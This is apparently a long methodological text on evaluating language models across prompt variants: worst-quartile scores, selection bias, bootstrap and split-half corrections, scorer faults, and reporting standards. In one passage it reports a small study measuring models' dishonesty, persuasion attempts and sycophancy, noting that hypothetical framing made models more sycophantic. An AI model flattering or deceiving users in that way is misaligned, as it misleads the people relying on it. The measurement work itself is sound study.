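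They study prompt optimization, in which a program rewrites a starting prompt many times and keeps the version that does best. Researchers often judge such a program by the worst-group gain, which is the new prompt's accuracy on its worst group minus the starting prompt's accuracy on its own worst group. This figure involves two selections, the best of many prompts and the worst of several groups.

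Marchenko and Somov tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on three benchmarks. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and the eight groups are identities that the comments mention. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the examples come from ten genres. The task in the third is to identify toxic comments in six languages. Besides the starting prompt, they used 36 other prompts for CivilComments, 33 for MultiNLI and 20 for the third benchmark. Some of these other prompts came from optimization programs, and the rest were one-line edits that made the starting prompt stricter or more lenient.

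To find how large a gain luck alone would produce, they redrew the test examples at random 4,000 times. In each redraw they subtracted every prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt was truly better than the starting one, and recorded the largest gain that remained. The average of these is the chance baseline:

| Benchmark | Best worst-group gain | Chance baseline | How often chance did at least as well |
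|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 74% |
| MultiNLI | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 1.4% |
| Toxicity in six languages | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 13% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. Only the gain on MultiNLI was clearly larger than chance would produce. On all three benchmarks, the gain expected from chance was about three times as large for worst-group accuracy as for accuracy over the whole test.

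In the redraws, picking a minimum did the most harm when no group was clearly the weakest. On CivilComments, the group that looked worst stayed the worst in only 47% of redraws, and the minimum was too low by an estimated 1.3 points. On each of the other two benchmarks, one group was clearly the weakest and stayed the worst in more than 90% of redraws. The bias there was about 0.1 points.

Averaging the worst quarter of groups helps somewhat. Marchenko and Somov split each test set into random halves 100 times and compared all pairs of prompts, leaving out the one-line edits. When one half showed a statistically distinguishable difference, they checked whether it held in the other half:

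| Score compared | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum over groups | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Average of the worst quarter of groups | 68.5% | 92.9% |
| Mean over groups | 89.0% | 97.1% |

The worst quarter contains only two groups on both benchmarks, so its score is still noisy. Even when two halves of the data gave almost equally precise estimates, they could lead to different conclusions. Across 12 random halves of CivilComments, the share of prompt pairs with a distinguishable difference on the worst quarter ranged from 0% to 11.4%. Smoothing the minimum further, by giving some weight to every group, raised replication almost to the level of the mean. Marchenko and Somov do not consider this a remedy, because the smoothed scores rank prompts almost as the mean does and so lose much of the focus on weak groups.

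In another experiment, Marchenko and Somov kept the examples and the model's answers but changed the groups. On MultiNLI, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt over the whole test, but none was significantly better on the worst of ten random groups of the same examples. The average size of the differences had not changed, but each group held only a tenth of the examples, so the uncertainty was about √10 times as large. A tester who spreads a fixed number of answers over more prompt variants loses precision on each variant in the same way.

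A minimum can also fail to show a real gain. In the six-language test, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%. Accuracy on German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, which became the new minimum. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 2.4 points, which was not significant, although the 6.1-point gain on Amharic was. A developer who improves accuracy on the worst wording may likewise see little change in the minimum or the worst-quartile score.

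Gains that passed these checks did not transfer to other models. Four prompts significantly raised Gemma's accuracy on the group that was worst at the start. On GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, none of the four produced a significant gain, and three of the eight results were significant losses. One prompt raised Gemma's accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered that of each of the other two models by 3.4. Selection bias would shrink a gain towards zero on new data but wouldn't turn it into a significant loss, so the prompts probably fit Gemma's particular errors.

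Four gains and two further models are little evidence for a general rule, and all three benchmarks require yes-or-no answers. But intuition is a poor guide to such noisy scores. Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions before collecting the data, of which five held, four held in part and nine failed.

### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

The most direct remedy is to use different items for choosing the worst variants and for scoring them:

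1. Split the items at random into halves A and B, using the same split for all variants.
2. Calculate the variant accuracies on A and choose the lowest quarter of the variants.
3. Average the accuracies of those variants on B.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure over many random splits, and average the results.

A variant that scored low on A only by chance is no more likely than the others to score low on B. If every variant has a true score of 80%, the split-half score will therefore be about 80%.

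Marchenko and Somov used this method to test whether optimization programs had discarded a better prompt than the one they returned. Picking and scoring the best candidate on the same test data suggested that the programs had lost 2.1 points on average. The loss disappeared (−0.1 points) when the best candidate was picked on one half of the data and scored on the other, over 200 splits.

The split-half score errs in the opposite direction from the ordinary one. With only half of the items, the tester will sometimes choose the wrong variants, and these are better than the truly worst ones. For 20 variants whose true accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected scores under independent errors are:

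| Items | Ordinary worst-quartile score | True worst-quartile score | Split-half score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| 500 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |

On average, one of the two estimates is too high and the other is too low, so a tester can report both. If they are far apart, the test needs more items.

Split halves can also show whether the data are reliable enough to compare models. Suppose the variant effects from the two halves correlate at r₁ for one model and r₂ for another, after adjustment to the full number of items. The expected correlation between the two models is then at most about √(r₁r₂), even if wording affects both identically. For worst-group gains on CivilComments, Marchenko and Somov found r₁ and r₂ values of 0.33 and 0.08, which give a maximum of about 0.16. The same limit could partly explain the weak agreement between models on bad prompts.

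### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the original one. The tester draws N items with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each item's answers under all variants together. The tester then calculates the variant accuracies, chooses the lowest quarter again and records its average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded averages shows how much the worst-quartile score could vary. Keeping the original quarter would leave out the uncertainty about which variants belong in it.

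The bootstrapped scores average less than the original worst-quartile score because each redraw adds a second layer of noise. Adding this difference back to the original score corrects only about 41% of the selection bias when all the variants are equally good. The original noise has a standard deviation of s and the combined noise has one of √2·s, so redrawing lowers the average by only a further 0.41 × 1.21s, while the full bias is 1.21s. The correction works better when the real differences between variants are large.

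To test whether the variants differ at all, the tester can adapt the chance baseline. They first calculate each variant's original accuracy minus the mean, then subtract that difference from the variant's accuracy in every redraw. This makes the variants equally good, so only noise separates them. The average gap between the mean and the lowest quarter in these adjusted redraws is the gap to expect by chance, and it accounts for the variants sharing the same items. If the adjusted gap is at least as large as the observed one in, say, 30% of redraws, the test gives little evidence that wording matters.

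### Repeating the unchanged prompt

Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. To measure this effect, a tester can run the original prompt as many times as there are variants, with no change in wording, and calculate a worst-quartile score over the repeats in the same way as over the variants.

Suppose the lowest quarter of 20 repeats is 1.5 points below their mean, and the lowest quarter of 20 variants is 4 points below theirs. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so if the variation is roughly normal, the gap due to wording is about √(4² − 1.5²) = 3.7 points on these items. Subtracting one gap from the other would overcorrect for chance.

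The number of repeats needed depends on what the tester wants to know. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times to obtain the full range of results on data science tasks. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused requests, a single run agreed with the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs agreed for 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs. All these figures are for judging one prompt at a time. Measuring accuracy over 500 items takes fewer repeats of each item, because averaging over the items removes much of the randomness.

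*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) applies a rule from the researcher Evan Miller for accuracies over many items. The tester runs 100 random items ten times each and calculates two variances: the average variance between repeats of the same item, and the variance of the items' average scores. R repeats are enough when the first variance divided by R is much smaller than the second. For example, if both are 0.08, dividing the first by ten gives 0.008, so more than ten repeats would hardly improve the estimate. But repeats can't correct for an unlucky sample of items, so they complement the bootstrap.

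A small project in 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of wording from chance. The testers gave 14 models alignment tests for three unwanted behaviours: dishonesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They ran each original prompt 20 times and each of its 26 variations four times. The results were inconsistent between models and between tests. More capable models were not reliably steadier, and larger prompt changes did not reliably have larger effects. In the sycophancy test, almost all the models' results varied more across the variations than across repeats of the original prompt. The same was true of most models in the other two tests, but the pattern was less clear.

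The honesty and persuasion tests had only two original prompts each, so each variation's score came from eight answers. When the true rate is 50%, eight independent answers have a standard error of 18 points. The worst quarter of 26 equally good variations would then be more than 20 points from the mean by chance. The clearest effect was that presenting a request as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, but this framing may change what the user is asking as well as the wording.

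### Estimating the distribution from few runs

A complete test of 100 variants on thousands of items is expensive, but using fewer items per variant makes the selection bias worse. Suppose a tester spreads 200 answers evenly over 100 variants that all have a true accuracy of 80%. Each variant gets two items, so about 4 variants will score 0%, 32 will score 50% and 64 will score 100%. The lowest 25 would average 42%.

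PromptEval, the method from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduces this problem by combining information across variants and items. It first picks a small set of variant-item pairs so that every variant and every item appears about equally often. It then fits a model from educational testing, in which variant i has a quality $\theta_i$ and item j has a difficulty $\beta_j$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

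A variant that happened to get hard items is no longer at a disadvantage, because the model accounts for their difficulty. The better versions of PromptEval also calculate $\theta_i$ from features of the prompt, such as its line breaks or a numerical summary of its text, so the results for one prompt also affect the estimates for similar prompts. Each variant's estimated accuracy combines the observed answers with the predicted probabilities for pairs that the tester did not run, and the tester can average the lowest quarter of these estimates.

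In experiments with open models from 2024, PromptEval estimated quantiles over 100 templates on MMLU using about as many model answers as running two templates in full. Estimating the median often took only 200 answers, but quantiles near the ends took more. With 20 templates instead of 100, PromptEval still did better than plain averages, but by a smaller margin.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, who developed PromptEval, did not test the average of the lowest quarter. Their results still limit the error in that average to at most four times the average error over all quantiles. PromptEval's statistical model also simplifies by assuming that a better variant helps on every item, whereas Sadrieh found that much of the variation comes from particular combinations of template and item. A tester who relies on PromptEval for a worst-quartile score should run the variants it places lowest on more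 items and use those results for the score.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use a related strategy for tasks that take a model several steps. They run a small pilot to find which steps contribute most to the uncertainty of the lower-tail average, then use most of the remaining runs on those steps. On a financial question-answering task with six model calls, the version with a safeguard against misleading pilots had a mean squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than estimates from complete runs of the task. The final score includes only the new runs, so chance results in the pilot don't count towards it. The equivalent for prompt variants would be to test those near or below the quartile boundary on extra items.

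### How many variants are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a method for choosing the number of variants. The tester first chooses which kinds of rewording to include and sets a tolerance; the paper suggests an error of at most 1 point with 90% confidence. The tester then runs a cheap reference model on the benchmark under 100 random variants. For each smaller number n, the tester draws many subsets of n variants and checks how far their averages are from the average of all 100. The smallest n that stays within the tolerance is the number of variants to use for all the other models.

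The number of variants needed differed across benchmarks and models. Results from Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a small model can serve as the reference. However, the subsets all come from the same 100 variants, so their averages necessarily approach the overall average as n nears 100. If the recipe gives a number close to 100, the tester should start again with more variants.

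Lior and colleagues designed the recipe to estimate the mean and the variance, but the variance check is too loose at the suggested setting. They apply a tolerance of 0.01 to both, and the variances they report for five models on three benchmarks are all about 0.005 or less, so almost any sample of variants would pass the variance check. The recipe therefore provides little information about the low end of the distribution.

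A tester can adapt it by comparing worst-quartile scores instead of means. This takes about twice as many variants for the same precision if variant accuracies are normally distributed, because fewer of the variants contribute to the score. With a standard deviation of 4 points, estimating to within 1 point with 90% confidence takes about 43 variants for the mean and 88 for the worst-quartile score. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the numbers are about 11 and 22.

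These numbers assume that each variant is tested on enough items to make the noise in its accuracy negligible. Lior and colleagues did not study how the number of items affects the recipe. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, they drew a new set of 1,000 questions for each variant, and this sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of more than one percentage point. A tester who draws new questions for each variant will overestimate the effect of wording, and adding variants won't correct the error.

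## Whether the worst variants show a real weakness

A worst-quartile score can be much lower than chance variation would explain and still not show a weakness in the model. The program that marks the answers may misread them under some prompts, a rewording may have changed the question, or the variants may be unlike the prompts people write. All three problems can distort the worst-quartile score much more than the mean, because each variant in the worst quarter counts four times as much in that score as in the mean.

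### Answers that the scorer misreads

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a fault of this kind in their own scoring program. One of their five variants asked the model to think step by step and give the letter of the answer on the last line. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, their five main models scored between 9.8% and 19.8% under this variant, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% over the other four variants.

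The program counted a reply as correct only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter. The models usually opened with a word such as "Looking" or "First" and put the letter in the middle of a closing sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee had kept the replies, so they could score them again:

| How the answer was found | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| First character of the reply or of its last line | 9.8% to 19.8% |
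| Search backwards for an option letter standing alone | 47.2% to 71.2% |
| Search for phrases such as "the correct answer is" | 71.0% to 84.8% |
| Add "Final answer:" to the reply and let the model pick A, B, C or D | 73.2% to 89.6% |

The last method gave an average of 80.8%, about the same as the 79.6% under the other four variants. The phrase search worked poorly on Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated a letter over and over or reached the length limit. That model scored 71.0% with the phrase search and 89.6% with the forced choice.

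The scoring fault would have lowered a worst-quartile score much more than the mean. For Llama-3.2-3B, the published figures imply a worst-quartile score over the five variants of below 23% with the original scorer and at least 67% with the forced choice. The mean rises only from 62% to 75%.

The low scores are still useful to some readers. The prompt asked for the letter on the last line, and a company whose software reads only the start of that line would have lost the same answers. But those answers were lost because the models didn't follow the format, so they are weak evidence of how much science the models know.

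Scoring faults can also favour one model over another. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its answer had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program could not find an answer in 98% of EuroLLM-1.7B's replies on ARC-Challenge, but did not have this problem with the 9-billion-parameter version. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treated the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer, so a model lost the point if it answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points.

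### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring artifact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from rigid scoring. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones, all from 2024 or early 2025, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the models with each benchmark's conventional method, which for multiple-choice questions means comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. They also asked another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each written reply matched the correct answer.

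On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, so by the √3 limit the worst three of the 12 templates could average at most 0.9 points below the mean. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, though on GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

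This comparison changes what is scored as well as the scoring rule. Option probabilities measure what the model would write immediately after the prompt, while the judge reads a complete reply. Several templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so a bare letter was not the natural next word. The experiment is strong evidence against using option probabilities with such templates, but weaker evidence about scorers that read whole replies. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions and found almost the same stability as with the judge.

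Human graders confirmed the judge's verdicts in most cases, but they found that some answers changed between templates. Hua and colleagues had three students grade the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall and 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that templates matter little. It could equally mean that templates matter for about a quarter of the questions and that the gains and losses mostly cancel. A worst-quartile score over templates depends on whether they cancel, and Hua and colleagues have good evidence that they mostly do.

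*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how sensitive judge models are to the wording of their own prompts. The researchers gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two wordings of the judging instruction, and ran each wording twice. They then compared each judge's agreement with itself across wordings to its agreement across repeated runs of the same wording. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, by 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and by 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Only the drops for coherence and truth were clearly above the researchers' threshold of 2 points after they allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

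These judging tasks are harder than the one Hua and colleagues set, because the judge has no correct answer to compare with. They also got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A judge that has the correct answer and the same instruction for every variant therefore probably scores factual questions reliably, but a worst-quartile score based on quality ratings may partly reflect the judge rather than the model being tested.

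Prompt effects persist in better models. Romanou and colleagues found that changes to single words, such as typing errors, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points. The same model lost almost nothing under their paraphrases, which fits the results of Hua and colleagues, whose templates were all cleanly written.

To detect a scoring fault, a tester can save every reply, score all the variants again with a second method and recalculate the worst-quartile score. If it rises sharply, the first scorer caused at least part of the gap. A quicker check is to count the replies for each variant in which the scorer found no answer. If it marked 60% of the replies right and found no answer in another 30%, the model's accuracy is somewhere between 60% and 90%. This count misses cases where the scorer extracts the wrong letter, so someone should also read a sample of the replies marked wrong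 under the worst variants. A multiple-choice score well below guessing also suggests a scoring fault.

### Variants that ask a different question

If a rewording changes the question, the model may be right to answer differently. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rewording changes the question. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded short scenes from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, in five specified ways, and human annotators checked 4,452 of the results. A paraphrase was valid if it made only the requested kind of change, sounded like something a person would write, and kept the meaning. The third column below is derived from the published rejection rates and reasons. In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-4o and the second is for DeepSeek.

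| Kind of rewording | Valid | Rejected because the meaning changed | Annotator agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92%, 89% | 2%, 4% | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Other prepositions | 82%, 65% | 2%, 2% | 0.76, 0.92 |
| Synonyms | 77%, 62% | 9%, 20% | 0.23, 0.16 |
| African American English | 72%, 76% | 0%, 1% | 0.45, 0.59 |
| Active to passive or the reverse | 33%, 39% | 21%, 11% | 0.51, 0.33 |

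One paraphrase changed the meaning by replacing a preposition, so that a candidate "for a software company" became a candidate "from a software company". Most rejected paraphrases had other faults, such as unrequested edits or stilted phrasing. But each rejection has only one recorded reason, so the meaning may have changed more often than the third column shows. Agreement on synonyms was barely better than chance, with most disagreements over whether a sentence sounded natural.

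Checking variants by program takes less work but is less reliable. Chataigner and colleagues filtered paraphrases by similarity in meaning, how improbable the new sentence was, and rules for each kind of rewording. Among the paraphrases that passed, annotators judged 93% of the formal ones valid, but only 43% of those that switched between active and passive voice.

Many researchers use a language model to check whether two questions mean the same thing. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to judge paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 65% of the paraphrases written by Qwen2.5-3B and 99% of those by Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B's rate was high largely because it changed very little, and only 5% of its paraphrases counted as highly diverse. DeepSeek-V3 also accepted 96% of its own paraphrases, which is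 hardly an independent check.

How many variants pass depends on what the check requires. Romanou and colleagues used a looser standard, under which a change only has to preserve the correct answer and the information needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the cases passed. A model judged samples of every kind of change, and three experts also labelled the riskiest kinds, such as deleted or merged words. This standard is reasonable for measuring accuracy on questions with fixed answers, although it allows prompts that nobody would write.

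A check that prompt variants are equivalent can miss a serious error. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark after review, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge. A model-based check had unanimously found the pairs equivalent, but it relied on the program that generated them instead of the pairs themselves. The new audit confirms that both templates allow the same answers and that "yes" means the same in each, but Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that two instructions ask for the same judgement.

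Variants that change the meaning of a question tend to fall in the worst quarter, so checking a random sample of all variants understates how common they are there. Suppose two of 20 templates change the question and get the lowest scores. They make up 10% of the set but 40% of the worst quarter. When each item has its own paraphrase, a variant may change the question for some items and not others. If 20% of the paraphrases in a synonym variant changed the question, the variant's score could drop by up to 20 points without any weakness in the model.

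People who don't know the scores compare the worst-scoring variants with the original prompts. They also review some high-scoring variants, so that they don't expect faults. They can also answer a sample of the questions in both forms. If their accuracy drops along with the model's, the rewording made the questions harder or changed their meaning. The tester then removes the altered questions from every variant, so that all the variants still share the same questions, and recalculates the scores.

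### What the set of variants contains

The worst-quartile score also depends on how many easy variants surround the hard ones. The invented model B scores 90% under six variants, 60% under V7 and 40% under V8. If the tester adds eight near-copies of V1, for instance with one space more or less, the worst quarter grows from two variants to four and takes in two scores of 90%:

| Set of variants | Mean accuracy | Worst-quartile score |
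|---|---|---|
| Original eight | 80 | 50 |
| With eight near-copies of V1 | 85 | 70 |
| With eight near-copies of V8 | 60 | 40 |

The worst-quartile score rises by 20 points although the model and its two bad variants have not changed. This can happen unintentionally, because a tester who asks a cautious model such as Qwen3-8B for a hundred paraphrases will get many near-copies. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a model may make questions easier by rewriting them in more standard language.

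Free paraphrasing can also leave out whole kinds of wording. When Chataigner and colleagues applied their filters to paraphrases written without specific instructions, most passed as formal style or synonym changes, and very few as preposition changes. These proportions are rough because the filters make many errors.

A tester can detect this dependence by removing one variant, or one family of similar variants, at a time. In the results from Romanou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had a worst-quartile score of 70.4% over 16 variants. Without the variant that puts five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, the score would be about 74%. The second figure is the better measure for readers who consider such prompts unrealistic.

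### Sampled and searched variants

The variants most relevant to everyday use are a random sample of what people type. Chataigner and colleagues point out that privacy restrictions make such data scarce, so they reword prompts using rules based on linguistic studies of how people vary their language. These rewordings are a substitute for a random sample, since the rules describe kinds of variation but not how common each kind is.

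Other researchers search for variants that make the model fail. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) starts from word problems with slots for names, objects and numbers. A program changes one slot at a time and keeps the versions it estimates to be hardest for the model. To estimate difficulty, it compares the model's internal state on each version with its states when it answered other versions of the problem correctly. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on the versions it found as on randomly chosen ones. The experiment shows how much a search can lower accuracy, although these versions are not strictly prompt variants, because a new number usually changes the correct answer.

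Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to paraphrase factual questions and rewarded it when another model then answered wrongly. It got no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged that the paraphrase had changed the meaning. They tested GPT-5 on questions from SimpleQuestions that it had originally answered correctly. GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of them after one paraphrase, and on 26.0% under at least one of five. If failures were independent across the five paraphrases, the second figure would be about 41%, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain questions.

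These rates probably overstate the effect of wording. Yu and colleagues count only questions that the model first got right, so the rates can include lucky guesses that turn into errors but leave out wrong answers that turn into right ones. Training against a judge also rewards any change of meaning that the judge overlooks. The 26.0% figure is based on the worst wording of each question, which is a harsher measure than the worst quartile of variants.

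A more basic problem is that a search selects variants because they fail, regardless of how often people use them. Suppose people use 1,000 wordings equally often, and a model scores 90% under 990 of them and 40% under the other ten. The worst-quartile score over all 1,000 is 88%. A random sample of 20 wordings contains none of the bad ones about 82% of the time, and its worst-quartile score is then 90%. A search that puts all ten bad wordings into a set of 20 gives a worst-quartile score of 40%, which applies to 1% of users. A longer search can lower the score further without changing the risk to an ordinary user.

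Searched variants can also distort comparisons between models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested about 40 prompts per task on six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Choosing the prompts adversarially could put any of the six in first place, including models that ranked last under the default prompts.

A search is the better way to find out whether a failure exists at all, or what a determined attacker could achieve. It can also produce useful training data. Mondorf and colleagues found that training on harder versions improved robustness more consistently than training on easier ones. To find out whether a worst-quartile score from a search is informative about ordinary use, a tester can compare it with the score on a random sample of real prompts that were not used in the search.

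### Weighting variants by use

If a tester knows roughly how often people write each variant, the worst-quartile score can cover the worst quarter of requests instead of the worst quarter of variants. The tester sorts the variants from the lowest accuracy to the highest, adds up their shares of requests $w_i$ from the bottom until the total reaches 0.25, and counts only part of the last one if necessary:

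$$c_i = \min\Big(w_i,\ \max\big(0,\ 0.25 - \sum_{j<i} w_j\big)\Big), \qquad W_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{0.25}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i\,x_i$$

When all variants have equal shares of requests, this is the fractional rule for the ordinary worst-quartile score. Suppose instead that 2% of requests to model B arrive as V8, 8% as V7 and 15% as each of the other six. The worst quarter of requests is then the 2% scoring 40%, the 8% scoring 60% and 15% scoring 90%, which average 76.4%, compared with an unweighted score of 50%.

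Weighting also removes the effect of near-copies. If V1 and its eight copies divide V1's 15% among themselves, the score stays at 76.4%.

The shares can come from a sample of logged prompts sorted by type. The logs should supply only the shares, and each variant's accuracy should come from a common set of items, because people who make many typing errors may also ask different questions. The shares of rare variants are hard to estimate precisely. If 20 of 1,000 logged prompts match V8, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%. Every percentage point that moves from a 90% variant to V8 lowers the weighted score by 2 points, so this uncertainty alone can shift the score by almost 4 points.

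Weighting by use also gives small groups little influence on the score. If the 2% of requests in V8 all come from people who write in a particular dialect, those people get 40% accuracy, while the weighted score is 76.4%. A tester concerned about such a group needs to look at the accuracy under that group's wording.

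## What an evaluation report should state

An evaluation that uses several prompt variants should report the worst-quartile score next to the mean accuracy, with enough detail for readers to check both. Few, if any, published tests report a score for the lowest quarter of prompt variants. Marchenko and Somov averaged the worst quarter of data groups, not prompt variants. Romanou and colleagues published the accuracies needed to calculate the score but did not calculate it. Most other studies report the mean, the best variant's score or the range.

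### Scores for the best and the typical prompt

Mizrahi and colleagues proposed four scores in 2024, each for a particular purpose. With accuracies on a scale from 0 to 1, they are:

$$\text{MaxP} = \max_i S_i \qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S_i$$

$$\text{Sat} = 1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP}) \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{Sat} \times \text{MaxP}$$

MaxP, the maximum performance, is for a developer who can choose the best template and build an application around it. Mizrahi and colleagues advise that developer to confirm the choice on new items. They want the makers of language models to report AvgP, the mean accuracy, as standard. Sat (saturation) is high when the best template is not much better than the average. CPS, the combined performance score, is for someone choosing a model to handle many tasks, for example in a general chatbot whose users can see and write the prompts.

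None of the four looks directly at the weakest variants, and CPS can reward a model that has some. Here are the scores of the invented models A to D:

| Model | MaxP | AvgP | Sat | CPS | Worst-quartile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.806 | 0.76 |

CPS ranks B and C first and A last, the reverse of the ranking by worst-quartile score. If the mean stays the same, a higher maximum raises CPS until the maximum is halfway between the mean and 1, even though scores on other prompts must be lower to keep the mean unchanged. That is a drawback in a score meant for chatbots, because some users will write the prompts that get low scores.

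Mizrahi and colleagues found that on LMentry, models based on Meta's LLaMA did about as well as those based on Google's T5 under their best templates, but worse on average because they did badly under many paraphrases. To show this, they plotted the share of templates under which each group of models scored above 5%. This share of usable templates was the closest they came to measuring performance under the worst templates.

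### Ranges and consistency

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, reported the mean, the minimum and the maximum over ten prompts, together with a consistency rate. This is the share of pairs of variants that lead to the same answer, averaged over the items:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\text{pairs of variants with the same answer to item } j}{K(K-1)/2}$$

The consistency rate is the share of prompt pairs that lead to the same answer. It can't replace a score for the low end because it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. If nine of ten prompts lead to one answer and the tenth to another, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the rate for that item is 80% even if the nine are wrong. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same consistency rate on MMLU-Pro, 72.0% and 70.8%, although the newer model's mean accuracy was 6.6 points higher.

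The minimum reported in SCORE excludes one of the ten prompts, which sharply lowered every model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. The prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter and then to conclude with a sentence containing that letter. Nalbandyan and colleagues disclosed that they left it out of the rest of their analysis to avoid exaggerated claims. The exclusion is defensible because the two instructions conflict, but it makes a large difference to low-end scores. In a worst-quartile score over ten variants, that prompt would have had a weight of 40%.

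Even without it, the spread on MMLU-Pro in SCORE was between 1.3 and 15.2 points, depending on the model. *MMLU-Pro* had reported much smaller spreads on the same benchmark with 24 different prompts, generally about 2 points and at most 3.74. The worst-quartile score can fall below the mean by at most three quarters of the spread, which is 2.8 points in that test and 11.4 in SCORE. The two tests used different models as well as different prompts. A reader who sees only "MMLU-Pro, several prompts" can't tell which case applies.

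*MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) is a rubric that grades benchmarks on 44 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. For a high mark on prompt robustness, a benchmark needs at least 50 varied prompts per task, the four scores from Mizrahi and colleagues, and the distribution of scores across prompts. Reporting only the accuracy under the best prompt earns a low mark. When the researchers graded nine cybersecurity benchmarks, most got low marks for prompt robustness, though they did well on reproducibility. The rubric has no separate criterion for the weakest prompts, but readers can calculate a worst-quartile score if a benchmark publishes the full distribution.

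### An average over the worst 5% of prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses a tail average as its main score, but over different prompts instead of variants of one prompt. The researchers gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each answer from 0 to 1 for four kinds of harm: bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. After combining the judges' ratings, the researchers converted each harm rating h to −log(1 − h) and added up the four results. A rating of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the total and a rating of 0.9 adds 2.3, so severe harm counts heavily. The main score is the average total over the worst 5% of the prompts (about 45).

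The scores ranged from 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.4 for Llama-3.1-405B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the judges, although the judges did not know which model had written each answer. The table published by Abhishek and colleagues only weakly supports their argument that averages hide large differences in the tail. Ranking the models by mean instead of tail average would swap only one neighbouring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When two models' means are within 10% of each other, their tail averages differ by at most about 13%.

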